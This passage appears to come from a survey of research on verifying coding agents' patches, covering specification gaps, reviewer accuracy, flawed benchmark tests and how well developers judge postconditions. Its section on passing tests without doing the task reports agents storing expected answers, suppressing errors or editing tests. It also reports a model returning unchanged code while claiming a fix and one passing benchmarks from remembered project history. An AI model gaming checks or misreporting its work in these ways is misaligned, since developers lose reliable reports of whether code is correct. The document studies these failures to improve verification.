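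An agent that asks about everything would be a burden, so Trinh and colleagues score questions by combining precision (the share of questions that concern a real gap) with recall (the share of gaps that the questions resolve).

```
score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them with 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, which gives a combined score of 14.5%. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward based on this score, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. In *Asking What Matters*, a small model trained to write questions matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions per issue instead of 5.1. Its training rewarded questions that users could answer, since a user who reports a crash usually can't describe the internal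 state of a cache.

### Inference on real repositories

Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, kept the original wording of 163 requests from 31 Python and Java projects rather than deleting text, which creates gaps that the requester never left. They reconstructed the requirements each request left unstated, an average of 4.53 per task, from the discussion, the developers' patch and the tests. A model drafted these requirements, and two of the researchers reviewed every one. The agents could not ask questions.

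Zhou and colleagues tested three coding agents with six models each, and an average of 31.5% of the runs succeeded. Another model read the record of each failed run and identified the earliest stage at which the agent had gone wrong. Depending on the combination of agent and model, between 24.5% and 46.0% of all runs failed because the agent had missed or misunderstood a requirement, which was the most common kind of failure for most combinations. Its classifications matched people's on 46 of 50 failures, so errors in classification are unlikely to explain the result.

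The agents were best at recovering the purpose and scope of a request. They were worse at details such as code structure and the meaning of data, where the agent Codex recovered only about 42% of the requirements. This is surprising, because a repository should show its conventions more clearly than it shows a user's purpose. But some of these requirements may not have been recoverable. The researchers derived them partly from the finished patch, which can contain choices the developer made while writing it that nobody could have predicted from the request.

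An agent needs to be very reliable on each requirement to get a whole task right. If it had a 90% chance of inferring each of 4.53 requirements correctly, independently of the others, it would get all of them right in about 62% of tasks. With a 95% chance, that would rise to about 79%.

### What a change should leave alone

A request to change an existing program describes what should be different. It rarely lists what must stay the same. Let f be the old program, f′ the new one and D the set of inputs that the request concerns. The intent of the change then has two parts:

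```
for every x in D:       f′(x) does what the request asks
for every x outside D:  f′(x) = f(x)
```

The second part is easy to infer as a general rule, and the old program gives the right answer for every input outside D, so inference is easier here than for a new program. The difficulty is finding the boundary of D.

In one task from Zhou and colleagues, a user of OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool, reported that importing tab-separated files removed spaces at the ends of values even with trimming switched off. The same importer also handles comma-separated files, which the report did not mention. The unstated requirement was that the importer must still handle those files the same way. The developers' patch changed two settings that apply only to tab-separated files. A patch to code shared by both formats could have fixed the reported problem but broken comma-separated imports.

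The boundary can also be unclear within a single function. Suppose a user of the order log complains that order 7 is missing, and gives [7,7,7] as the input and [7] as the right output. An agent might satisfy the complaint by changing `remove_duplicates` to keep one copy of any number that occurs more than twice. But if another customer cancels a reinstated order, the log contains [8,8,8,8], and the new function returns [8] where the old one correctly returned an empty list.

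An agent that always changes as little as possible will make the opposite mistake of fixing too little. Some bug reports in AutoCodeRover's evaluation mentioned only one of several similar cases, and the developers fixed the others too. In the OpenRefine task, the developers wanted the similar case left alone. The agent can sometimes find out which situation it is in by running the program. If the import of comma-separated files also removed spaces when trimming was switched off, the two formats would probably share a bug. If the right change depends on what users rely on, the agent may have to ask.

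Translating a program from one language to another is an extreme case, because D is almost empty and nearly all of the intent is to preserve what the program does. Lahiri mentions work in which a model first described the source program in informal specifications, which made the translations more accurate. Even here, the developer may not want to preserve everything. For example, someone may move old C code to Rust to get rid of its memory errors.

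### How to settle the dispute

None of these studies compares an inferred specification with one confirmed by the requester. Most of them use simulated users, and *SWE-RPG* relies on what developers eventually did. SpecRover's evaluation uses pull request titles, which are too short to reveal most disagreements.

A better study would start with requests for changes to real projects. Before anyone wrote a patch, an agent and a colleague who knows the project would each write down the specification they inferred without asking questions. A tool would then look for inputs on which their specifications differ from each other or from other plausible readings of the request, much as TiCoder looks for tests that tell its candidate programs apart. The requester would say what the program should do with each input, or that it doesn't matter. She would answer before seeing any code, because a tidy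 patch might persuade her to accept whatever it does.

The researchers would count a disagreement only if it matters, for example because the requester would reject the patch over it or because it would cause an error elsewhere in the program. For `remove_duplicates`, a disagreement about [7,7,7] would count if the log can contain reinstated orders. A disagreement about output order would not count if every caller sorts the list.

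If the agent's specifications needed no more of these corrections than the colleague's, projects would have little reason to make an agent ask questions that they don't make a person ask. If the requester often had to correct both, that would support Lahiri, and the corrections would show which kinds of request need a question. The researchers would also have to follow the merged changes for some months, because a requester can confirm a specification that is wrong, just as the user with the failing checkout would have approved the retry.

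## Whether passing the checks means the change is right

After confirming what she wants, a developer often learns only that the agent's patch passed its checks. How much this should reassure her depends on how often the checks are wrong and what fraction of the agent's patches are correct. Ruan and colleagues published the counts needed to work this out for SpecRover's reviewer agent, which judges a patch together with a model-written test. Of 119 patches, 42 were correct and 77 were wrong. The reviewer accepted 26 of the correct patches (61.9%) and 26 of the wrong ones (33.8%).

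Bayes' rule combines these figures. Let p be the share of patches that are correct before the review, a the share of correct patches that the reviewer accepts, and b the share of wrong patches that it accepts. The share of accepted patches that are correct is then:

```
a × p / ( a × p + b × (1 − p) )

= 0.619 × 0.353 / ( 0.619 × 0.353 + 0.338 × 0.647 )
= 0.50
```

Now suppose the same reviewer checks patches from a better coding agent, which gets 80% of them right. Out of 1,000 patches, the reviewer accepts 495 of the 800 correct ones and 68 of the 200 wrong ones, so 88% of the accepted patches are correct, even though the reviewer has not improved. It also rejects 437 patches, of which 305 (70%) are correct, so most of its rejections are now false alarms.

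If most of the patches a tool approves are correct, the reason may therefore be that the coding agent writes mostly correct patches. To judge the reviewer, a developer needs to know a and b. The 88% may also be too high, because it assumes that b stays the same. A better agent's remaining mistakes are probably subtler, and the reviewer might accept more of them.

SpecRover seems to count a patch as "correct" if it passed the benchmark's hidden tests, but only 56 of the 93 patches that passed were equivalent to the developers' own fixes. If the same proportion holds among the accepted patches that passed, only about 16 of the 52 accepted patches (30%) were equivalent.

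### When the code and the check share a mistake

The calculation treats all wrong patches alike, but some are harder for a particular reviewer to catch. For example, a reviewer that misreads "remove duplicates" the same way the coding agent did will accept the wrong function as readily as a correct one.

The table shows the effect, assuming that 80% of patches are correct and that the reviewer accepts shared misreadings as often as correct patches. The second reviewer is hypothetical and accepts 95% of correct patches and 5% of patches that are wrong for other reasons.

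| Wrong patches that contain a shared misreading | Accepted patches that are correct, SpecRover's rates | Accepted patches that are correct, better reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 98.7% |
| Half | 83.8% | 88.4% |
| All | 80.0% | 80.0% |

In the last row the review doesn't help, because the accepted patches are no more likely to be correct than the rest. Shared misreadings also weaken the better reviewer more, because it catches nearly all other mistakes, so they make up almost all the mistakes it misses. The SpecRover column is only an illustration, since the measured 33.8% already includes any misreadings that its agents shared.

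If the same model wrote the code and the tests, both can contain the same mistake. Some incorrect patches pass even tests written by a project's own developers.

### Patches that pass the developers' tests

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so Wang and colleagues first ran all the other tests in each project. This exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%). One Django patch encoded session data in a new way that was incompatible with the existing decoding function.

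They then had a language model write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' fix, or the reverse. They found such a test for 260 patches (29.6%), and most of these patches had passed every developer-written test. A difference in behaviour doesn't prove a patch wrong, so they inspected 77 of the 260 by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
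| Uncertain | 51 |

Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else. In SymPy, for example, creating a point with real coordinates failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" if evaluation was switched off. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, but the agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, a case that no test in the benchmark covered.

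Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, counting every uncertain patch as correct. If all the uncertain patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%. The range is wide because the researchers could not decide in two-thirds of the cases, even though they had the developers' fix, the tests and a concrete input on which the two patches differed. They also describe issue statements in the benchmark as under-specified, which would explain some of the uncertainty.

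A patch that changes nothing still passes every regression test that the project passed before. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) manually compared 212 model-written changes with the human originals and found that GPT-4o sometimes returned the code unchanged while claiming to have fixed the bug.

### What maintainers would merge

A patch can behave correctly and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures this difference. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 agent-written pull requests for 95 issues. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written the code.

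They also reviewed 47 of the developers' original fixes, all of which had been merged, and accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore divides the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches. Across all the agents' attempts, the test score was 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' score.

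Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, so "half would not be merged" does not mean that half were wrong. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments as human contributors normally can, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't satisfy maintainers. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

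Static analysers also find problems in working code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write 600 functions and ran static analysers on them, which reported defects in about two-thirds and security weaknesses in about one-third. However, they had chosen these tasks because earlier code for them had many warnings, and a warning may concern something harmless, such as an unused parameter. In Python and Java, model-written code had more security warnings and more severe ones than human code, while in C, human code had more of the serious memory errors.

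### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests also fail patches that are right. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. These were problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

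- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description did not mention. In one from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A correct patch that gives the function another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that nobody had requested. One SymPy problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.
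- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The 59.4% cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit looked at problems that a model had failed repeatedly, and flawed tests are one cause of such failures. But the roughly 82 flawed problems it found are alone 16% of the 500, well above the 5% to 10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. This doesn't contradict the audit, since METR's sample was small and came from three projects, while the audit deliberately targeted problems that were likely to have flawed tests.

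OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The engineers said the main flaw was tests that check too little, so that incomplete patches pass, in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

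The best models now pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, or 587. If the agents' count is right, only 531 tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. Some of these passes probably come from tests that check too little. Others may come from lucky guesses at what the tests require, or from memory, since the projects are public.

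A failed test therefore gives a reviewer reason to look more closely at the patch but doesn't prove it wrong. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that a wrong expectation in a test can also change the direction of an agent's repair. An agent that keeps editing until every test passes could then turn a correct patch into a wrong one.

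### Tests by the model that wrote the code

A coding agent often writes its own tests after writing the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how well such tests detect the agent's own mistakes. Five models each wrote ten solutions to every task in three sets of Python problems. For each task, the researchers kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest reference tests, and they left out tasks where the fault was easy to find. The model that had written the faulty solution then wrote tests, either in the same conversation or in a new one that contained only the task description.

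A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. The difference was statistically significant for all five models.

The models seem to have treated the code as the specification. Given both the code and the description, they detected only about two percentage points more faults than with the code alone. A test that expects whatever the faulty code returns will always pass. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that wrong expected values explain their results, although they did not examine these values directly. They could rule out some other explanations, because the better tests were no more numerous and ran no more of the code.

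Even the better figure leaves three faults in four undetected. If 80% of an agent's patches are correct and its tests never fail a correct one, a patch that passes has an 82% chance of being correct when the tests were written after the code, and an 84% chance when they were written from the description. These figures are pessimistic because the study excluded easy faults. It also used small or inexpensive models, and stronger models may be less easily misled by their own code. But even in a new session, a model can misread the same description again.

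### Reviews by the same model or a different one

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 documents, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. The reviewers were the same model in a new session, GPT-5.4, and two Gemini models. GPT-5.4 and the author model did not differ significantly on a combined measure of precision and recall, but they found partly different errors. Together, one review from each detected 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the author model.

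The experiment is only weak evidence for using a second model. The mixed pair did not detect significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer. The weakest Gemini model did no better than the author model. Only ten of the documents were code, and Song, the sole author, could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

A more basic problem is that the errors were planted rather than caused by the author model misreading a request, so the experiment can't show whether a different model would avoid that mistake. Song cites less encouraging evidence from Kim and colleagues (2025), who analysed more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike.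 If the same is true of code, a reviewer from another company is less independent than it seems, and may become even less independent as models improve.

A model might also favour its own code when reviewing. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's on 75.2% of problems, while a neutral judge, Gemini, chose Claude's on 63.4%. After the researchers removed differences in surface style, no significant preference remained. Even before that, DeepSeek usually preferred the other model's code. So the bias, where it exists, seems to come from features such as comments, which a tool can strip before the review. Stripping them would not help if the code and the review rest on the same misreading of the request.

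Model reviewers can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes "systematic overcorrection", in which models with no tests to run judge correct code faulty. This lowers a in Bayes' rule, so the reviewers reject more good patches for the same protection against bad ones.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent that can see a test can pass it without solving the problem. It can store the expected answer and return it for that input, suppress the error that the test looks for, or edit the test. In Philipp's work on verified security software, the agents that assumed their own failing proof conditions were true did something similar. Training that rewards passing tests can encourage this behaviour, because a stored answer earns the same reward as a working function.

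Knowledge of the answer can have the same effect on a benchmark. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. For one Django problem, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. It passed by using information about the project's later history, which it could not do for a private project or a new feature. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor estimate of p, the share of patches that are correct before review.

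Researchers usually detect such behaviour with a second set of tests that the agent never sees. If 90 of 100 programs pass the visible tests and only 70 pass the hidden ones, 20 programs need an explanation. Some may contain stored answers, and others may be honest attempts that fail on a case the visible tests did not cover. The hidden tests may also check for something that was not in the task description, like the SymPy tests that covered three bugs instead of one. An agent that followed the description exactly would then appear to have cheated.

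A hidden test suite therefore needs checking too. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the researchers tested theirs by writing 16 deliberately broken programs, with faults such as precomputed answers, suppressed errors and boundary mistakes. The suite caught 15. It missed a program that sorted the caller's list in place, because the only test for that fault used a list that was already sorted. A version of `remove_duplicates` with the same fault could return the right numbers and still scramble the order log for the rest of the program. The researchers also tried to trace each hidden test to a sentence in the task description, but two tests they had flagged as untraceable still reached the main experiment.

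### Countermeasures with some evidence

The results of Konstantinou and colleagues support writing the tests from the request before any code exists, or at least in a session that doesn't include the code. When the model was given the code, it did much worse than when it was given only the description, even when it was asked to summarise the code first, reason step by step or verify its own tests. The advantage of using only the description persisted when the researchers made the descriptions vaguer. This is reassuring because real requests are often vague, though the tasks in that part of the study were very simple.

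Finalizing the tests early also makes it harder to fit them to the code, provided that the agent cannot edit them afterwards. Some can stay hidden until the patch is finished. A project that does this should first try the hidden tests on a few broken programs, as the researchers with the 16 programs did. The agent will sometimes fail a hidden test because the request was incomplete, so the project should ask the developer about failures. Early tests can still be wrong, but a developer who approves [1,3,4] as the expected output before the agent starts removes one misreading that neither a new session nor a hidden suite would reliably catch.

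Evidence also supports generating tests to find differences between two programs. Wang and colleagues compared their method with two general test generators on 133 patches. Their method found a difference in behaviour for 56 patches, and the other tools found none, partly because they often failed to produce any tests. The method needs the developers' correct fix, which a reviewer does not have. She could instead have two different models write the patch independently and look for inputs on which the two versions behave differently, as TiCoder does with its candidate programs. Like TiCoder, this approach would miss a misreading shared by all the programs it compares.

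Property-based tests derived from the bug report can also help. Those of Kang and colleagues rejected more than twice as many wrong patches as the best alternative. But a rejection is weaker evidence that a patch is wrong if the check also rejects many correct patches. Suppose a check rejects 40% of wrong patches and 10% of correct ones. It is four times as likely to reject a wrong patch as a correct one, but only 1.5 times as likely to accept a correct patch as a wrong one, so a developer should give more weight to a failure than to a pass. Still, if 80% of an agent's patches are correct, half of the rejected ones will be correct, so she should examine the failing input before discarding the patch.

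### Following changes after the merge

All these studies judge patches before a real merge or without one, mostly on public benchmarks. A more direct approach is to measure how often merged changes later cause problems and whether this depends on their justification. He, Agarwal and colleagues report figures on reversed changes, but they do not distinguish, for example, changes with a confirmed specification from those with only passing tests.

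A company could record the justification for each change at merge time, using categories such as existing tests only, tests written by the coding agent, tests fixed in advance, a confirmed specification, a proof, or an independent review. After a year, it would count the changes that developers had reversed or repaired and the failures they had traced to each change.

Simply comparing these groups would be misleading because teams demand more evidence for risky changes, so the changes with the strongest justifications might cause the most trouble. The company would have to assign the extra check at random among changes of similar risk. The count would also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Improta and colleagues cite a study of AI-written changes in real repositories in which many of the problems researchers found were never fixed. So the company would also need people to closely examine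 a random sample of merged changes, without knowing which justification each change had.

Suppose 5% of changes checked with ordinary tests later need a repair, and a better check would reduce this to 3%. The company would need about 1,500 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A large company whose agents open thousands of pull requests could collect these quickly, but it would have to wait months for the mistakes to appear.

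## Whether developers can judge the justifications they are given

A developer has to decide whether to accept a patch when it arrives, though its faults may not appear until months after the merge. Most justifications help only if she can judge something short more easily than the code. TiCoder shows her a test, Lahiri would have her confirm a postcondition, and SpecRover gives her a few sentences about why the patch works. Kleppmann would let her skip reading the code once a checker has accepted the proof, but if she can't tell a wrong specification from a right one, she may accept code that has been proved to do the wrong thing.

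### Judging postconditions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. The researchers used 26 small functions from HumanEval. For each function, they chose one correct and one incorrect postcondition from those that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for Endres and colleagues. The incorrect postconditions were unsound, meaning that each rejected at least one correct output. The researchers left out postconditions that were trivial or had only a syntax error.

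Each participant judged ten postconditions. For each one, they saw the function, its English description and the postcondition, and the researchers told them to assume the function was correct. They decided whether the postcondition was correct, rated how completely it described the function, and gave their confidence from 0 to 5.

| | Participants called it correct | Participants called it incorrect |
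|---|---|---|
| Correct postcondition | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| Incorrect postcondition | 51.0% | 49.0% |

Participants accepted slightly more than half of the incorrect postconditions. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the postcondition was correct or whether they had judged it correctly.

Part of the gap between 73.9% and 49.0% comes from a general tendency to answer "correct". Someone who accepted 62% of the postconditions at random would correctly judge 62% of the correct ones and 38% of the incorrect ones. The participants did 11 or 12 percentage points better on each kind, so they could tell correct postconditions from incorrect ones, but not well.

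Their judgement would filter out few mistakes in practice. When Endres and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe a function's whole behaviour, 63% of its assertions were correct. If a developer judged those assertions as accurately as the participants did, 71% of the ones she accepted would be correct. This improvement of eight percentage points would take her more than a minute and a half per assertion. The real share of correct assertions might be higher than 71%, because the experiment left out some of the mistakes that are easiest to spot.

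Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that expertise in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. But participants who caught an incorrect postcondition took longer on average (123 seconds) than those who accepted one (97 seconds).

### Two mistakes in one assertion

The paper's main example is `has_close_elements`, a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It should return True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. A model wrote a postcondition for it. Written as an `if` statement, with `ret` as the value that the function returns, it amounts to this:

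```python
if ret:
    assert any(abs(x - y) < threshold
               for x in numbers for y in numbers if x != y)
```

It seems to say that if the function returns True, some pair of different elements must be close together. With a threshold of 0.5, it behaves as follows:

| List | Function returns | Is that right? | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1.0, 5.0] | False | Yes | Accepts |
| [1.0, 1.2] | True | Yes | Accepts |
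| [1.0, 5.0] | True | No | Rejects |
| [1.0, 1.2] | False | No | Accepts |
| [2.0, 2.0] | True | Yes | Rejects |

The fourth row shows that the postcondition is incomplete. Python skips the assertion whenever the function returns False, so a function that always returned False would pass. The last row shows that the postcondition is also unsound. The condition `x != y` was probably meant to stop the assertion from comparing an element with itself, but it compares values instead of positions, so it skips two separate elements that are both 2.0.

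Only 17.6% of participants who judged an incorrect postcondition for this function recognised that it was wrong, while 76.9% of those who judged a correct one recognised that it was right. The percentages for a single function are rough because about 14 people judged each postcondition.

Here is one way to repair both mistakes:

```python
assert ret == any(abs(numbers[i] - numbers[j]) < threshold
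                  for i in range(len(numbers)) for j in range(i))
```

Everything after `ret ==` could serve as the body of the function. For a function this small, a developer has as much to understand in the complete postcondition as in the code. A weaker postcondition would be easier to read but would rule out fewer mistakes.

The experiment similarly shows that people tend to be better at judging less useful postconditions. Participants were more accurate on postconditions that contained a type check, but Endres and colleagues found that type checks reject only 27% of wrong programs. Participants were less accurate on implications, which often express more useful requirements. Among the correct postconditions, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with the share of bugs that each one catches, so Kaufman and colleagues' conclusion that developers have an intuitive understanding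 of completeness seems too generous.

### Explanations that restate the assertion

A tool could add an explanation in English to help the developer understand the postcondition. Kaufman and colleagues varied the explanation as well, and in one of five conditions they left it out. Their four kinds of explanation would look like this for the two assertions about `remove_duplicates`:

| Explanation | Example |
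|---|---|
| Exact | The output contains exactly the numbers that occur once in the input. |
| Over-specified | The output contains exactly the numbers that occur once in the input, in the same order. |
| Under-specified | Every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input. |
| Incorrect | Every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and the order is the same. |

The under-specified explanation is true but leaves out the second assertion, so an empty list would satisfy it. The incorrect one also leaves out that assertion and adds a requirement about order that neither assertion contains.

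Participants were no more accurate with an explanation than without one, although the researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan that explanations would help. Even exact explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, and participants took longer with them, about 115 seconds per postcondition compared with 94 with no explanation.

Under-specified explanations may do harm. Participants who saw one were significantly less accurate than those who saw an exact explanation, and more confident than those who saw none (4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5). They judged 54.3% of the postconditions correctly, compared with 62.7% for participants without an explanation. The confidence result is firmer, because the difference in accuracy only just reached statistical significance and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

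The same problem could affect Hickey's certificates, which are simple statements that follow from a full specification. Every under-specified explanation also follows from its postcondition, and a developer who reads a true but partial statement may think she has understood the whole specification. A tool could reduce this risk by listing the requirements that a certificate leaves out.

All the explanations in the experiment restated the assertion. None gave a reason for the behaviour or an input on which the assertion would fail, so the results don't show that SpecRover's explanations of its patches are useless. Other research that Kaufman and colleagues cite is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that formally verified assertions can improve people's understanding of a program. Li, Treude and Turel (2025) found in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* that comments can make programmers more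 likely to adopt AI-generated JavaScript. If comments increase adoption without improving judgement, programmers will also accept more wrong code.

### How ten developers reasoned

To find out why people missed the mistakes, Kaufman and colleagues had ten more programmers think aloud while each judged five postconditions. The researchers chose the three functions where accuracy differed most between correct and incorrect postconditions, and the two where it differed least.

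Many participants compared the postcondition with the description clause by clause. This worked well for a function called `any_int`, whose incorrect postcondition simply lacked one of the requirements in the description. It works badly if every requirement seems to be there. Another function, `common`, returns the sorted unique elements that two lists share, and had this incorrect postcondition:

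```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The postcondition is wrong, although the words "sorted", "unique" and "common" each seem to have a counterpart in the code. For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the function rightly returns [1], while the expression on the right gives [1,1]. It counts the repeats in the result and ignores those in the first list. Only 10% of participants in the main experiment noticed the error.

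The pair [1,1,2] and [1,4] immediately shows the mistake, but people rarely started by looking for such a counterexample. They used failing examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a mistake. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 answers, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

Only 11 of the 50 answers were wrong. If every answer was a definite verdict, the published counts imply that these ten people caught 24 of the 30 incorrect postconditions and accepted 15 of the 20 correct ones. They caught mistakes much more reliably than the 86 people in the main experiment, even though the researchers deliberately included functions that had fooled many of those 86. Perhaps having to explain their reasoning made them check it. Ten people are too few to establish this, but the result suggests that how developers review an assertion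 matters as much as their ability.

### Judging concrete tests

The user study of TiCoder had a more encouraging result. Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, three short Python tasks:

- decide whether a string consists of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by one underscore
- find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0
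- find the largest product of an increasing run of neighbouring numbers in a list

GPT-3.5 had written four faulty programs for each task, and the researchers added a correct one. The participant had up to 15 minutes to decide which program on the screen, if any, was correct. Each participant used a different assistant for each task. The first assistant showed all five programs. The second asked whether two tests were right, and the third asked for the outputs of two inputs. The second and third then removed the programs that contradicted the participant's answers, leaving three or four if the answers were correct.

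| | Five programs, no questions | Approve or reject two tests | Supply two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluation | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced participants' reported mental effort. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance.

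These programmers often rejected wrong justifications, unlike most participants in the other experiment. In the first task, both tests had a wrong expected output. One required the function to accept "Hello_world", which has a capital letter. Everyone who had to approve or reject these tests rejected them.

The results of the second task are a reason for caution. One test gave 0 as the smallest number missing from [1,2,4,6], and everyone who saw it agreed. When other participants had to supply the output themselves, half of them answered 3, apparently overlooking that the count starts at 0. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the tool had suggested 3, some participants might have approved it. So everyone may have approved 0 partly because people tend to agree with a plausible suggestion.

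The assistants also narrowed the choice from five programs to three or four, so participants had fewer to read and a better chance of guessing correctly. Guessing alone can't explain a rise from 40% to 84%, but the study can't separate the benefit of thinking about a test from the benefit of having fewer programs to compare.

### Why both results may be true

Both studies used short Python functions, and participants in both had a description of the correct behaviour. The results most likely differ because a test concerns a single case. A programmer can judge whether "Hello_world" should pass by applying the description once, but to judge a postcondition she has to consider every input, and overlooking one case such as [2.0, 2.0] makes her answer wrong. This is conjecture, because neither study had the same people judge both tests and postconditions.

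The participants' tasks differed too. TiCoder's users chose among several programs, and the tool worked out which ones each answer ruled out, whereas people in the postcondition experiment had to work out the consequences themselves. The TiCoder study was also small, with 15 people and five faulty or correct programs for each of three tasks, so its 84% could easily be too high.

Neither study fully tests the assumption that a short specification is easier to judge than code. Kaufman and colleagues had no group that looked for mistakes in the code instead of the postcondition, and the same people might have missed even more mistakes there. The TiCoder participants who read only code got only 40% correct, but they had five programs to evaluate. The results show that people often misjudge postconditions, but they don't show that people would do better by ignoring them.

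A tool could combine the two approaches by showing which outputs a postcondition accepts and rejects for a few inputs. For `common`, it could show the developer that the postcondition rejects the output [1] for the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], and ask whether she agrees. She would be judging a concrete case, while the postcondition would still cover every input. The tool would have to choose the inputs well, and no experiment here tested whether developers judge postconditions better with such examples.

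### Labels and complex code

A project could also tell reviewers that an agent wrote the code, hoping they will check it more carefully. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people at a university three Java projects with 12 bugs in code that Copilot had written. They told half the participants where the code came from. Those participants fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others, and reported a higher mental workload. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 never realised that a model had written the code.

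Some bugs were hard to recognise because the code looked deliberate. In one task, Copilot had hard-coded the example's expected output instead of computing it. One participant assumed at first that the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in the code had a special meaning.

A later and much larger experiment found no such benefit. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a change and accept or reject a proposed revision of it. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but complexity did, with reviewers accepting more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

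The two experiments measured different things. In the study by Tang and colleagues, all the code participants checked contained bugs, so anything that made them more suspicious would improve their results. Singh and colleagues also included correct revisions, which suspicious reviewers would wrongly reject. A third experiment fits the idea that labels can make people suspicious. Rahman and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues showed 37 students changes labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine, and that the students accepted those with the machine label slightly less often. That study predates today's coding agents.

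*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers may stop noticing labels on AI-generated code if they appear on nearly every change, and that a label for a whole pull request hides which parts a person wrote or repaired. Because so many pull requests now come from agents, a bare "AI-generated" label does little to help reviewers choose where to look.

People seem to miss more when they have more to understand, which supports the case for shorter justifications. Even a short justification can be hard to judge, however. The incorrect postconditions in the 2026 experiment were slightly more complex than the correct ones, but this difference did not explain why people missed them.

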